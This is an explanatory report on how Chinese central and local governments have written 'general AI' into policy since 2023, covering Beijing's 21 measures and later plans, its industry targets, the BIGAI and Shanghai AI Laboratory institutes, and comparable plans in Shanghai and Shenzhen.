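# City AGI programs and state-backed AGI institutes in China

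## How is AI policy made in China, and when did general AI enter it?

Since 2023 the governments of Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and several other Chinese localities have issued plans to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), which some translators render as "artificial general intelligence" and others as "general-purpose AI". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. The plans offer developers computing power, data and money. Beijing also has two state-backed institutes whose researchers pursue general intelligence in different ways. Local officials write the plans largely in response to signals from higher authorities, so what the plans amount to depends a good deal on how Chinese policy works.

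### From the Politburo to the district

The Communist Party sets priorities, and several layers of government carry them out.

| Level | Examples | Usual output on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Party center | The Central Committee and its 24-member Politburo, under Xi Jinping | Short statements of priorities; proposals for each five-year plan |
| Central government | The State Council (China's cabinet) and its ministries | National plans, then narrower ministry plans |
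| Provincial level | Guangdong and Anhui; also Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing, four cities with the rank of a province | Plans with local targets, tasks and subsidies |
| Other cities | Shenzhen, Hangzhou, Wuhan | City plans and subsidy rules |
| Districts and counties | Binjiang district in Hangzhou | Sites, local support, daily dealings with firms |

The five-year plan, China's main statement of economic policy, shows how policy passes from Party to state. The Party's Central Committee first publishes proposals, which the government then develops into the full plan. The most recent, the 15th Five-Year Plan (*中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年（2026－2030年）规划纲要*, 2026), sets out the state's strategic aims and the government's priorities up to 2030.

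Instructions then go to the government bodies expected to carry them out. The State Council addressed *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) to every provincial-level government and every ministry and told them to carry it out. The industry ministry followed with an action plan for 2018 to 2020, one of several documents that filled in parts of the larger plan, according to *Translation* (2018) by DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy into English. The Diplomat's *China’s AI Agenda Advances* (2018) soon reported signs of activity at all levels of government, but noted that private companies had been working on AI before the state's more recent support.

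Local governments sometimes adopt central targets unchanged. The State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), which guides the spread of AI through the economy (the "AI+" initiative), set a 2030 target of more than 90 percent adoption for new smart devices and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. On 31 July 2026, the Chongqing Municipal Government gave its districts and departments the same 2030 target in *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026). It added a local target of more than 250 billion yuan (roughly $35 billion) for the core industries of the "intelligent economy".

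City-level policymaking is easiest to follow in Beijing. The *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024), which the Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform drew up with other city agencies, assigns each task to a named office: AI for schools to the education commission, a legal model to the Beijing High People's Court, and software for screening online content to the internet regulator and the police. Teams compete for the projects, with one winner for each flagship project and up to three for each pilot. For major projects, the city pays a share of the investment, up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million). For ordinary commercial uses, it promised "model vouchers" toward the cost of running or adapting a large AI model. Local officials can act before the full national text is issued. Beijing's agencies cited the national "AI+" drive in July 2024, but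 the State Council did not issue its detailed guidance until 2025.

Policy can also start locally, through pilot projects. In the 2017 plan, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council wanted regions with a strong base in AI to experiment with rules, training and new products, so that other places could copy what worked. Public money would guide investment, and the market would allocate most resources. A local program can therefore be an order from above, a trial for the central government, or a city's own attempt to attract an industry. Often it is a mixture, and a plan's wording seldom makes clear which part dominates.

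### How general AI reached national policy

The State Council's 2017 AI plan, *新一代人工智能发展规划*, set goals mostly in terms of money and rank. China's core AI industry would exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, by which time the country should be the world's primary center of AI innovation. The Chinese term for general AI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, occurs only once, in the first entry of a boxed list of eight fields of basic theory. That entry covers subjects such as decision-making with incomplete information and ends with data-driven mathematical models and theory for general AI. DigiChina's translators, specialists in Chinese technology policy, translated the term as "common AI", which suggests that they did not think it referred to AGI. The Jamestown Foundation, in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, later read the same words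 as early evidence of an AGI ambition.

One other passage comes closer to general AI. In it, the State Council called for theory that would bring learning and thinking near to or beyond human intelligence, but only for "hybrid" intelligence, in which people and machines work together. That is an ambitious research aim, but it falls far short of a program to build a machine that can do most of what people do. In *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a post for the research organization GovAI, Heide found that general systems rarely come up in the 2017 plan or in the documents that followed.

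The change came in the spring of 2023, a few months after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chinese officials prefer the wider term "large model", which also covers models of images, sound and video. Hannas, Chang and colleagues note in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025) that many people regard such models as a path to general AI, or as the only one. Jiang and Feng, reporting for the South China Morning Post, presented the Politburo's next move in the context of the stir that ChatGPT was causing.

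On 28 April 2023 the Politburo met to discuss the economy. *Chinese leadership analyzes economic situation, work* (2023), the English account by the official news agency Xinhua, contains one sentence on AGI, which says the leadership called for "attaching importance to artificial general intelligence", for work on an "innovation-friendly environment", and for efforts to "ward off risks". The first phrase signals that AGI is a priority, but comes with no date, budget or ministry assignment. The Chinese for the second is closer to "innovation ecosystem", and local officials took it to mean what developers lack, above all computing power and good data. The third added a note of caution, and the local plans also included safety and security provisions.

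The Politburo's sentence on general AI comes between lines on new-energy vehicles and consumer demand, in a statement that later covers housing, local government debt and the summer power supply. In this context, the Politburo appears to have been treating general AI as a promising industry. The statement includes no description of a machine with human-level ability or of what China would do with one.

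Even so, this was the first Politburo readout (the published summary of a meeting) to promote general AI, according to Heide. It was apparently also the first time the term had appeared in a statement attributed to Xi, according to Irene and Westgarth in *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance*, an issue of the newsletter ChinaTalk. Within weeks, Beijing's municipal government published two documents on general AI, one setting out measures and one on partnerships with industry. *Chasing Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper by Tao, Han and colleagues from the consultancy Sinolytics, traces later guidelines in Guangdong and Anhui to the Politburo meeting.

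Some local governments, though, were interested in general AI before the Politburo mentioned it. Irene and Westgarth point out that Beijing's government began funding an "AGI Innovation Park" in 2021, and that in 2022 Hangzhou's Binjiang district published an admiring profile of a start-up founder who hoped to change the world with AGI. In 2019, the national prosecutors' newspaper ran an opinion piece on who bears criminal responsibility for the acts of "AGI robots". The Politburo therefore gave cities that were already interested a reason to spend more on general AI, and gave other cities a reason to start.

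After that, the central leadership returned to AI but gave general AI little emphasis. The Politburo holds a study session roughly every six weeks, with an outside expert and a speech by Xi. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counts only two on AI, in October 2018 and April 2025. The official account of the second session, available in an edition from the Washington think tank CSIS, is headlined *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调 坚持自立自强 突出应用导向 推动人工智能健康有序发展*. The headline stresses self-reliance and practical application and does not mention general AI. As of March 2025, Tao and colleagues judged that the central government had not formally made AGI a policy goal.

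A year later general AI entered the five-year plan. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the sentence, in which the government encourages work on several technologies, including embodied AI (AI that learns and acts through a physical or simulated body), and says it will explore development paths for general AI. One participant thought half a sentence in a 140-page document was very little for such an important invention. Another said the term had appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017. The reply was that the 2017 document was not a five-year plan, and that a five-year plan commits state resources in a way the earlier plan did not, because its priorities usually affect the promotion of provincial leaders. For a study of local programs, that difference matters more than the length of the sentence. Still, "explore" is a cautious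 verb, and the sentence does not specify what kind of general AI the government hopes to develop.

### One term, two meanings

The uncertainty begins with the Chinese word *tongyong*, which can mean "general", "universal" or "in common use". In 2017 the State Council used it simply to describe general-purpose chips. Joined to the word for AI, it can describe either a machine with general intelligence or a system that serves many purposes. The state-run Economic Daily, which Heide quotes, defined general AI by its "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", without comparing it to human ability. Translators render the term differently. On its English website, the Beijing Municipal Government uses "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" throughout its summary of the city's 2023 measures, even when describing customer support at banks or answers to questions about government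 services. CSET's translators call the same measures a policy on "General Purpose Artificial Intelligence". Depending on the translation, an English reader would take the same document for the announcement of a race to build AGI or for an industrial policy for versatile software.

From here on, this report uses "general AI" for the Chinese term in policy texts and "AGI" only for AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. When an author or institute defines either term differently, the report includes that definition.

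### The institutes

Besides planning for industry, Chinese governments support laboratories set up in a legal form called the new-type R&D institution. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Development of New-Style Research and Development Institutions* (2019) defines these as independent legal bodies that do research and related services, draw on more than one kind of investor, and hire flexibly. They can register as non-profits, public institutions or companies. A board that includes the funders normally chooses the institution's head. The institutions set their own research topics, recruit in the open market and pay market salaries, and they must have a Party organization. Local governments may contribute buildings, equipment, staff housing and running costs. Funders of the non-profits receive no dividends.

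The arrangement lets a city pay for a laboratory without running it like a government department. It is also an example of local policy shaping national policy. According to *Guangdong’s New R&D Institutes*, a University of California brief, the ministry's rules built on local experience, and Guangdong had led the way.

Two non-profit institutes in Beijing matter most for general AI. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is best known for its large models. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) was founded in late 2020 and is directed by Song-Chun Zhu. CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* describes BIGAI as the only Chinese AI laboratory that openly takes AGI as its sole mission, and defines AGI as software that emulates or exceeds human cognitive ability on most tasks.

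BIGAI's aim is clear from its own statements. It is harder to tell whether city governments are pursuing AGI or only using the term, because an official who promises support for general AI may mean the kind of machine BIGAI wants to build, may mean a better chatbot for the tax office, or may just be repeating the Politburo's phrase.

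## What did Beijing's 2023 measures call for, and has the city kept the goal?

On 30 May 2023, a month after the Politburo's sentence on general AI, Beijing's government announced two AI policies at the closing ceremony of the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference, according to China Daily's *Beijing to establish AI innovation hub by 2025* (2023). One listed 21 measures to promote general AI, setting out what the city would do for developers. The other, an implementation plan for the whole AI industry up to 2025, contained the targets, including that an early form of general AI should appear by that year.

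The city passed its main industrial target a year early. It is much harder to tell whether it reached its goal for general AI, because officials set no test for that goal and most of the city's later plans have other aims.

### From draft to final text

Officials first published drafts of both policies for comment. In the South China Morning Post, Jiang highlighted the city's plan in the draft measures to fund computing power for AI companies and its admission that good Chinese text for training models was scarce. Both concerns carried over into the final measures. In its English summary, the Beijing Municipal Government promises public computing centers and new collections of Chinese text.

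Officials toned down one goal in the final implementation plan. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's draft, *北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）*, called for a major breakthrough in basic theory and a leading theoretical framework for AI. The final plan required only that the framework be "basically formed", according to Global Times' *AI industry scale in Beijing expected to reach 300b yuan by 2025* (2023).

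The final version was more modest about theory, but it kept the goal for general AI and the main figures for industry. The draft said 通用人工智能雏形显现, or "an early form of general AI appears". The word for "early form", *chuxing*, suggests an embryo or a rough first shape. Global Times described the final version as "artificial general intelligence taking shape".

The official summary of the final plan on the city's English website, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Implementation Plan for Accelerating Development of a Globally Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2023), leaves out the general AI goal and every figure. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's separate note explaining the draft, *关于《北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）》的起草说明*, gives the targets for the size of the industry but does not mention general AI in its account of the goals.

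### Computing power, data and the partners who supply them

*Beijing, Shanghai, and Shenzhen Bring Out Policies to Support AI Sector* (Jin, 2023) sorts the 21 measures into five subjects: computing power, data, models, applications and regulation. Computing power comes first, and Heide found that one city document describes the need for it as "urgent". American export controls had probably made the shortage worse.

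Measures 1 to 3 deal with that shortage. The city would arrange access to commercial cloud companies' existing machines and build public computing centers, which the draft implementation plan placed in Haidian and Chaoyang districts. It would also set up a single system to manage computing across several clouds and different kinds of chip, with faster optical links between them. Under the draft plan, Beijing would also seek capacity in Hebei, Shanxi and Inner Mongolia.

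At least part of this went ahead. In March 2025 the city's public AI computing platform passed 10,000 petaflops, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025). A petaflops is 10^15 operations a second, but the platform's total is hard to interpret without the numerical precision, which Chinese announcements often omit.

Measures 4 to 6 concern data. The city wanted large training sets, above all in Chinese, that developers could use legally, and licensed exchanges where companies could buy and sell data. It also planned bases for data annotation, which is labeling examples so that a model can learn from them, and a crowdsourcing platform where specialists would be rewarded for doing the finer labeling.

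The city holds a great deal of data, and according to Heide, officials planned to explore making more of it available for training large models. In the draft implementation plan, the science commission proposed special zones for public data on finance, transport and geography. After cleaning the records and protecting privacy, the city would open some data conditionally and authorize operators to run the zones.

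In May 2023, Beijing's economy and information technology bureau and two other agencies launched the "AGI Industry Innovation Partnership Programme" to recruit companies for this work, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing enlists Chinese Big Tech firms Alibaba, Baidu to boost AI models*. The first 39 partners fell into five groups: computing power, data, large models, applications and investment. Other companies could apply or wait for an invitation.

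The program made the city a broker of computing power and data. Heide reports that Alibaba's cloud subsidiary and the Beijing Supercomputing Cloud Center were to pool capacity, with subsidies, and that model developers in Beijing would apparently get priority. Nine organizations, including the city's Big Data Centre, formed the first data partnership. Baidu, Alibaba and the cybersecurity company 360 joined as developers of large models, which made Alibaba both a supplier of computing power and a company that needed it.

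Despite its name, the program had a commercial purpose. Its stated goal was an "AGI industry" that would support the digital economy. It called for more than ten commercial applications of large language models each year, a target the city could meet with customer-service systems alone.

### Models, and uses for them

Measures 7 to 10 cover the ordinary work of building large models. Measure 7 supports research on more efficient training, on reasoning and on open-source software. Measure 8 covers tools that clean, label and review training data. The city would also support platforms for testing models (measure 9) and the software that lets models run on AI chips, such as compilers and systems for training across many machines (measure 10).

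The implementation plan makes the importance of Measure 10 clear. In its draft, the science commission lists dependence on others for key technology among the city's main weaknesses and tells officials to steer model developers toward Chinese chips. Those chips are of little use to developers whose software will not run on them. The commission also proposes an alliance of companies that would build a generative model entirely on Chinese hardware and software.

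Measures 12 to 17 then list places to use the technology:

- government services, including advice on policy and quicker answers to residents' requests
- medicine, from directing patients to the right department to help with diagnosis
- scientific research, especially on new materials and drugs
- finance, for risk control, investment advice and customer support
- autonomous driving, with shared datasets and research on combining several kinds of sensor
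- city management, through the "urban brain", a system that brings together city data to help officials make decisions.

None of these uses requires AGI. Specialized software, or the large models that companies were already launching, could have handled several of them. If officials had replaced "general AI" with "large models" throughout, most of the 21 measures would have meant much the same, but Measure 11 is an exception.

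### Measure 11

In Measure 11, the city commits to basic theory for general AI and promises to explore new paths, naming general intelligent agents, embodied AI and brain-inspired AI. A general agent would perceive its surroundings, decide what to do and act in many settings, whereas a chatbot mostly responds to questions. Brain-inspired AI borrows structures or mechanisms from the nervous system, sometimes in the design of the chips.

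These are alternatives or additions to large language models. Heide, who worked from the Chinese texts, describes the city as supporting research on "alternative paradigms for developing general AI systems", along with basic theories of reasoning and of how agents behave. Measure 11 is therefore the best evidence in the document for the stronger meaning of the Chinese term, because versatile software already existed in May 2023 and a city that wanted only more of it would have had little reason to look for a new theory or a different approach.

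The evidence is limited, though. Measure 11 is one of 21 and comes after four measures on large models. The official summary gives no budget or deadline for it. A promise to explore is also a very weak commitment, as it is in the national five-year plan.

The implementation plan suggests who would do the exploring. Its first task is to support new-type R&D institutions working on general agents and scientific computing. In the draft, officials promise to "continue" this support and call for organized research directed at set goals. BIGAI, which already existed in Beijing, closely fits that description. According to a BIGAI brochure, the city's government work report for 2024, an annual statement of what the city has done and will do next, mentioned the institute's prototype agent, TongTong. BIGAI calls TongTong, a simulated little girl, the world's first general agent of its kind. If the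 brochure is right about the mention, city leaders considered the work worth showing off.

The search for other routes has continued, often without mention of general AI. In 2025 officials published draft measures for Zhongguancun Science City, a technology district in Haidian. The first article encourages research on new architectures for large models, on brain-inspired AI and on other "new paths". It allows up to 300 million yuan (about $42 million) a year for research, with up to 30 million yuan for a single project. The article resembles measure 11, which came without funding, but its stated aim is "disruptive" technology and it does not mention general AI.

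The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City" with Core Industries* (2025) reports that the city is also committed to "diversified technology roadmaps" and has established four new AI research institutions. A city with money and many scientists can easily support several approaches, and if large language models reach a limit, Beijing will have people working on something else.

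### Testing, security and human intent

The remaining measures, 18 to 21, concern supervision. Measure 18 calls for trials in Zhongguancun of "inclusive and prudent" regulation, a phrase that in Chinese policy usually means giving new businesses some room before regulators step in. Under measure 19, officials keep in regular contact with developers and help them through security assessments and algorithm registration. Measure 20 covers network security and personal data. Measure 21 sets up services and training for research ethics.

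According to Heide, regulators would have to assess models with "social mobilisation capabilities", meaning models that could influence public opinion on a large scale. The draft implementation plan applies the same test to online services. Political and social risk therefore triggered an assessment, and a model that wrote dangerous computer code but had no public audience would not obviously need one.

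Two other provisions come closer to what researchers elsewhere call AI safety. Heide found that the city wanted independent, non-profit bodies to create the tests for large models, so that developers would not be the only judges of their own products. He also found support for research on "intent alignment" (人类意图对齐), which means getting a model to do what its users want. Leading Western laboratories treat this as a central part of safety research. A model that follows instructions is also easier to sell, so the city may have had both safety and commercial reasons for supporting the research.

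The official English summary of the final measures mentions the testing platforms but not the non-profit bodies or alignment. The summary reduces each measure to two or three sentences, so the omission is weak evidence that officials dropped either idea. The implementation plan adds research on making AI systems stable, explainable, fair and safe. It also adds a second review by experts for research that raises serious ethical risks.

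Supervision does not seem to have held the industry back. By January 2026, developers in Beijing had registered more than 200 large models, 30 percent of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026). The city presents that number as an achievement, and local officials treat helping companies through registration as part of industrial policy.

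### Which targets did the city meet?

The implementation plan for 2023 to 2025 set numerical targets. In the draft, a vice-mayor responsible for science heads a task force that coordinates the city's agencies, and the city draws up a work plan each year. The table compares the main targets with what the city and others have since reported.

| Target for 2025 | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
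| Core AI industry of 300 billion yuan (about $42 billion) | Nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024; an expected 450 billion in 2025 | Met a year early |
| Growth of more than 10 percent a year | About 29 percent from 2024 to 2025 | Met in that year |
| Related industries above 1 trillion yuan | The figures for the core industry do not cover these | Not clear |
| Five to ten new "unicorns", private companies worth at least $1 billion | About 40 AI unicorns in all by January 2026 | Not clear, since the total includes older ones |
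| A much larger market share for Chinese chips and software, with the supply of key chips largely under Chinese control | Officials still proposed subsidies for Chinese computing power in 2025 | Doubtful |
| An early form of general AI | No agreed test | Depends on the definition |

The 2024 figure comes from the Beijing Municipal Government. The 2025 figures come from a speech by Yang Xiuling, director of the city's Development and Reform Commission, published in translation on the investment platform Webull. Yang said Beijing had more than 2,500 AI companies and about half of China's AI industry.

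Beijing did meet the first target, but this shows little about the policy's effect. The city already had many of China's leading AI companies and universities before 2023. The whole country's AI industry grew quickly after ChatGPT, so a target of 10 percent annual growth was not very demanding. The city also produces the figures itself and decides which companies count as "core".

The draft for Zhongguancun Science City offers companies up to half the cost of Chinese computing power, to a maximum of 20 million yuan a year. This suggests that work on chips remained, since officials would have less reason to offer that much if developers already preferred Chinese chips.

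The general AI goal is a different kind of target because whether the city met it depends on what "general AI" means. If it means software that can handle many kinds of task, early forms were on sale in Beijing well before the end of 2025, so the city was almost certain to meet the goal. If officials had BIGAI's idea of a general agent in mind, they could also point to TongTong. But if the term means AGI, someone would have to explain what an early form looks like and how to recognize one. The drafters did not explain this, so the city could claim success without proving it.

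### General AI in the city's later plans

The city's agencies issued a series of AI plans after May 2023. In September 2023 the city published a plan that covered 20 "future industries", including AI, and set 2035 as the target date for world-class companies, according to CSET's *Beijing Municipal Implementation Plan for Promoting the Innovative Development of Future Industries* (2023). The more revealing documents came later, when officials had to decide how to use working large models.

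The "AI+" plan of July 2024 builds on the practical side of the 2023 measures. It is mostly about using AI models and has no goal for general AI. In the plan's opening and goals, the Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform mentions general AI only when it cites the title of the 2023 measures. By the end of 2025 the city was to have three to five advanced foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses), 100 excellent models for particular industries and 1,000 successful cases of their use. The commission also set out to build an "AI-native city".

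General AI appears again in the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's plan for embodied AI from 2025 to 2027, *北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）*. Its first sentence calls embodied AI "an important technical path for achieving general AI", which treats general AI as not yet achieved and takes up one of the three routes in measure 11. The commission repeated the phrase in the note that accompanied the draft, *关于《北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）（征求意见稿）》的起草说明*.

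The term does not appear again in the plan. What follows is a program for a robot industry. By 2027 the city wants:

- at least 50 core companies
- at least 50 products in mass production
- at least 100 uses at scale, and total output above 10,000 robots
- two or three industrial clusters
- a dataset with entries in the tens of millions.

The research tasks are more ambitious than the targets. Officials want a "brain" model that understands its surroundings and breaks a complicated job into steps, and a "cerebellum" model that supplies the skills to carry them out. They also want a world model, which predicts what will happen next in a physical scene and can generate artificial training data. These would be useful steps toward a general agent and would also improve warehouse robots. The plan gives priority to factories, logistics and dangerous work.

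In the accompanying note, the science commission acknowledged that researchers had not settled on the right algorithms, hardware was expensive and few products had found a market. Its commercial reason for persisting was that China's supply chains and many possible uses might let the country lead the world in this field. General AI was part of the case for the plan, but the city could want a robot industry without believing that AGI was near.

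Task 13 of this plan, on robots for homes and elder care, also calls for theory and methods of "value alignment" between people and machines, with common tests of safety and trustworthiness. The same task encourages robots that find and plan tasks on their own. In 2023 the city wanted models to follow human intent, but a robot that chooses its own tasks also needs to know what people value, because no one will have told it exactly what to do.

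Other plans from 2025 use the word "general" for more modest goals. In May the city announced rewards for companies that make manufacturing more efficient by creating "general-purpose intelligent agents," according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Unveils 16 Measures to Boost AI-driven Industry Upgrades* (2025). Two years earlier, the city had treated such agents as a possible route to general AI.

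The city also expanded measure 14, on AI for research, into a separate three-year plan. Science and Technology Daily's *Beijing Releases Policy for AI-powered Research* (2025) describes the plan as the first local policy in China devoted to AI for science and reports that it aims to create a world-class industrial cluster.

In January 2026 Beijing launched the successor to its 2023 implementation plan. Wang (2026), a reporter for China City News, describes nine lines of action and a main target of expanding the core AI industry to more than 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) within two years. In 2023 the city had set that figure for the much wider group of related industries.

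To reach the new target of one trillion yuan in 2027, the industry would have to grow by about 49 percent a year from 450 billion yuan in 2025. In March the city gave its aim for 2026 as just over 550 billion yuan, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026). That would be growth of about 22 percent. If the industry only just reached that figure, it would have to grow by about 80 percent in 2027 to meet the target, unless officials changed what they counted. The target seems meant more to motivate the industry than to forecast its size.

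The city's 15th Five-Year Plan runs from 2026 to 2030, and agencies have written more detailed plans to carry it out. Three of these plans concern AI. One, *北京市“十五五”时期高精尖产业发展规划*, covers high-end industries, and its opening aims include raising them from 34.6 to 40 percent of the city's economy. Another, *北京市“十五五”时期现代化产业体系发展规划*, covers the industrial system as a whole and calls for research and development spending to stay above 6 percent of the economy. Neither plan mentions general AI in its opening aims.

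The plan for the digital economy, *北京市“十五五”时期数字经济发展规划*, has a more unusual indicator: the number of tokens for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that a model reads and produces. Officials want the number to rise from 5 million in 2025 to 20 million in 2030. They class this as an "expected" result, whereas their limit on the energy that data centers waste is "binding". With this target, the city treats AI as a utility that it needs to supply cheaply and in large amounts.

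The July 2026 measures on AI agents continue in that direction, treating agents as a market that needs chips rather than as a research path, as in 2023. Webull's version of the announcement appears to be machine-translated, with "smart devices" where the Chinese almost certainly means agents. The Development and Reform Commission and other departments encourage a "token economy", processors suited to agents that call on other programs and make frequent decisions, and chips that run models quickly and cheaply. The announced priorities include neither general AI nor a numerical target.

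The next table follows the term through the stated aims of each document, where officials put the results they most want others to notice.

| Document | Role of "general AI" in the stated aims | Numerical targets |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership program, May 2023 | Name for an industry built on large language models | More than 10 commercial applications a year |
| 21 measures, May 2023 | Subject of the whole document; measure 11 seeks a theory and new paths | None in the official summary |
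| Implementation plan, 2023–2025 | A goal: an early form by 2025 | Core industry of 300 billion yuan; related industries above 1 trillion; 5–10 new unicorns |
| "AI+" plan, 2024–2025 | Only in the title of the 2023 measures | 3–5 foundation models; 100 industry models; 1,000 cases |
| Embodied AI plan, 2025–2027 | A reason to support embodied AI; not among the targets | 50 companies; 50 products; 100 uses; more than 10,000 robots |
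| Action plan, January 2026 | Not in the headline target | Core industry above 1 trillion yuan within two years |
| Sector plans under the city's 15th Five-Year Plan, 2026–2030 | Not in the opening aims | High-end industries at 40 percent of the economy; 20 million tokens per kilowatt-hour |
| Measures on AI agents, July 2026 | Not among the announced priorities | None announced |

The city's wording has tended to follow the central government's, from general AI in 2023 to "AI+" a year later. Ambitious city officials would follow that wording whether or not they cared about AGI, so the term's fading is weak evidence that the city has dropped the goal. Research on other routes, which measure 11 encouraged in 2023, still had official support in 2025.

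## How do the plans of Shanghai, Shenzhen and other places compare?

Shanghai and Shenzhen issued AI policies at about the same time as Beijing, in late May 2023. The provinces of Anhui and Guangdong followed that autumn. None copied Beijing's whole plan. Shanghai concentrated on large models, Shenzhen on products and computing power, and Guangdong on building an industry. Anhui, a less wealthy province inland from Shanghai, set the boldest goal, to enter "the era of general AI" ahead of the rest of China.

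### Shanghai

Shanghai's May 2023 measures to attract private investment covered AI among other subjects. According to Huanqiu's *人工智能产业布局提速* (2023), the city wanted universities, state-owned companies and government departments to rent computing power from private owners, so that investors could count on customers.

Shanghai has the closer counterpart to Beijing's 21 measures. On 20 October 2023, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization and four other agencies (2023) announced 11 measures on large models in *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023－2025年）*. The document mentions general AI twice. In the covering notice, the agencies say they want to create an "innovation ecosystem" for general AI, almost exactly what the Politburo had called for in April. In measure 1, they support research on the basic theory of general AI, along with embodied AI, AI for science, models for running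 a city, and new model architectures and training methods.

Shanghai's measure 1 partly overlaps with Beijing's measure 11, in which Beijing promised to explore new paths to general AI. But Shanghai's agencies put the research after support for companies that build competitive large models, and they left out two of Beijing's three paths, general agents and brain-inspired AI. They did not present embodied AI as an alternative to large models either. Both a laboratory with an unusual theory of intelligence and a company that wanted to train its next chatbot more cheaply could apply for money under measure 1.

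The agencies also list manufacturing, drug development, computer chips, education, finance, design, self-driving cars, robots and government services as areas for using large models. They say state-owned companies and public institutions should open their operations to the technology and give preference to products that have passed testing. A new national-level center would test the products for performance, safety and ethics. As in Beijing, if a service could sway public opinion, officials would guide its developer through security assessments and algorithm registration. The agencies set no target for the size of the industry.

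By the end of 2024 general AI had disappeared from the city's main plan. The General Office of the Shanghai Municipal Government (2024), in *关于人工智能“模塑申城”的实施方案*, gave the new program a name that means roughly "models shape Shanghai". The document never uses the term "general AI". It describes three layers of model instead: basic models, models for a whole industry, and models or agents for a single job. Most of the text concerns the second and third layers, in six sectors:

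- finance
- manufacturing
- education
- medicine
- culture and tourism
- city management, down to tracking where builders dump excavated soil.

The plan's targets for the end of 2025 were 100,000 petaflops of computing power, about 50 successful uses of open industry datasets, and three to five incubators for large-model companies. Officials also planned a huge simulated city where developers could train robots and self-driving cars, and trials that would put more than 100 robots to work. Under the plan, investors might also receive shares in a company in exchange for computing power or training data instead of cash, an idea with no obvious parallel in Beijing's plans.

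The 2025 plans were narrower still. In March, the economy commission's *上海市关于促进智算云产业创新发展的实施意见（2025-2027年）* set a 2027 target of 200,000 petaflops, more than 70 percent of it under Chinese control. In July, its *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* offered companies vouchers for computing power, models and data. In August, *上海市加快推动“AI+制造”发展的实施方案* called for 3,000 manufacturers to adopt AI within three years. Even its section on basic research is aimed at industry. It calls for models that capture the physics of fluids, electromagnetism and vacuums, so that they can simulate industrial processes better.

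By early 2025, developers in Shanghai had registered 60 generative models, the second-highest total in China, according to 新民周刊 (2025), a Shanghai news magazine. The city's science commission, 上海市科学技术委员会, later reported that the total had reached 137. The magazine also reported that Shanghai's AI industry had passed 450 billion yuan (about $63 billion) by the end of 2024. That is more than Beijing reported for its "core" industry that year, but the two cities may not count the same companies.

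### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai also has a large public laboratory, Shanghai AI Laboratory, that has declared an interest in AGI. It opened in July 2020 as a new-type R&D institution backed by the city government, and it works closely with local universities. Its first head was Tang Xiao'ou, a founder of the computer-vision company SenseTime. Zhou Bowen, a former research chief at the online retailer JD.com, took over after Tang's death. The laboratory is best known for the Intern family of large models, many of which outsiders can download and adapt.

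Its researchers write about AGI openly, often in connection with safety. In *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), Zhou and three colleagues propose a "roadmap to trustworthy AGI". The name refers to a graph of safety against capability. They argue that progress should follow the 45-degree line, so that safety improves as fast as capability. They describe three layers of safeguards. The first brings a model's behavior roughly into line with human values, the second lets people inspect and correct the model as it works, and the third has the model examine and revise its own reasoning. Because this is a position paper, it is good evidence of the laboratory leaders' aims but poor evidence of their ability to achieve them.

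The laboratory also gives research grants. In 2025 it invited Shanghai institutions to study how best to manage basic research in AI. It offered up to three projects as much as 250,000 yuan each, with a second payment for the best.

Yet neither the 2023 measures nor the "models shape Shanghai" plan names the laboratory. The plan refers only to "research institutions" that develop basic models. This omission means that the laboratory's statements about AGI are a poor guide to the aims of the city's industrial policy, which different people wrote for a different purpose. It does not suggest neglect, because city officials can support the laboratory through other channels.

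### Shenzhen

Shenzhen adopted regulations to promote the AI industry in August 2022, before ChatGPT was released. *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (Standing Committee of the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress, 2022) has chapters on basic research, infrastructure, uses and governance. The city's current subsidy rules, *深圳市工业和信息化局打造人工智能先锋城市项目扶持计划操作规程* (Shenzhen Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau, 2026), define AI broadly, as the use of computers to simulate, extend or expand human intelligence. They list computing power, data, software, products and services as the main areas for funding, with no separate category for general AI.

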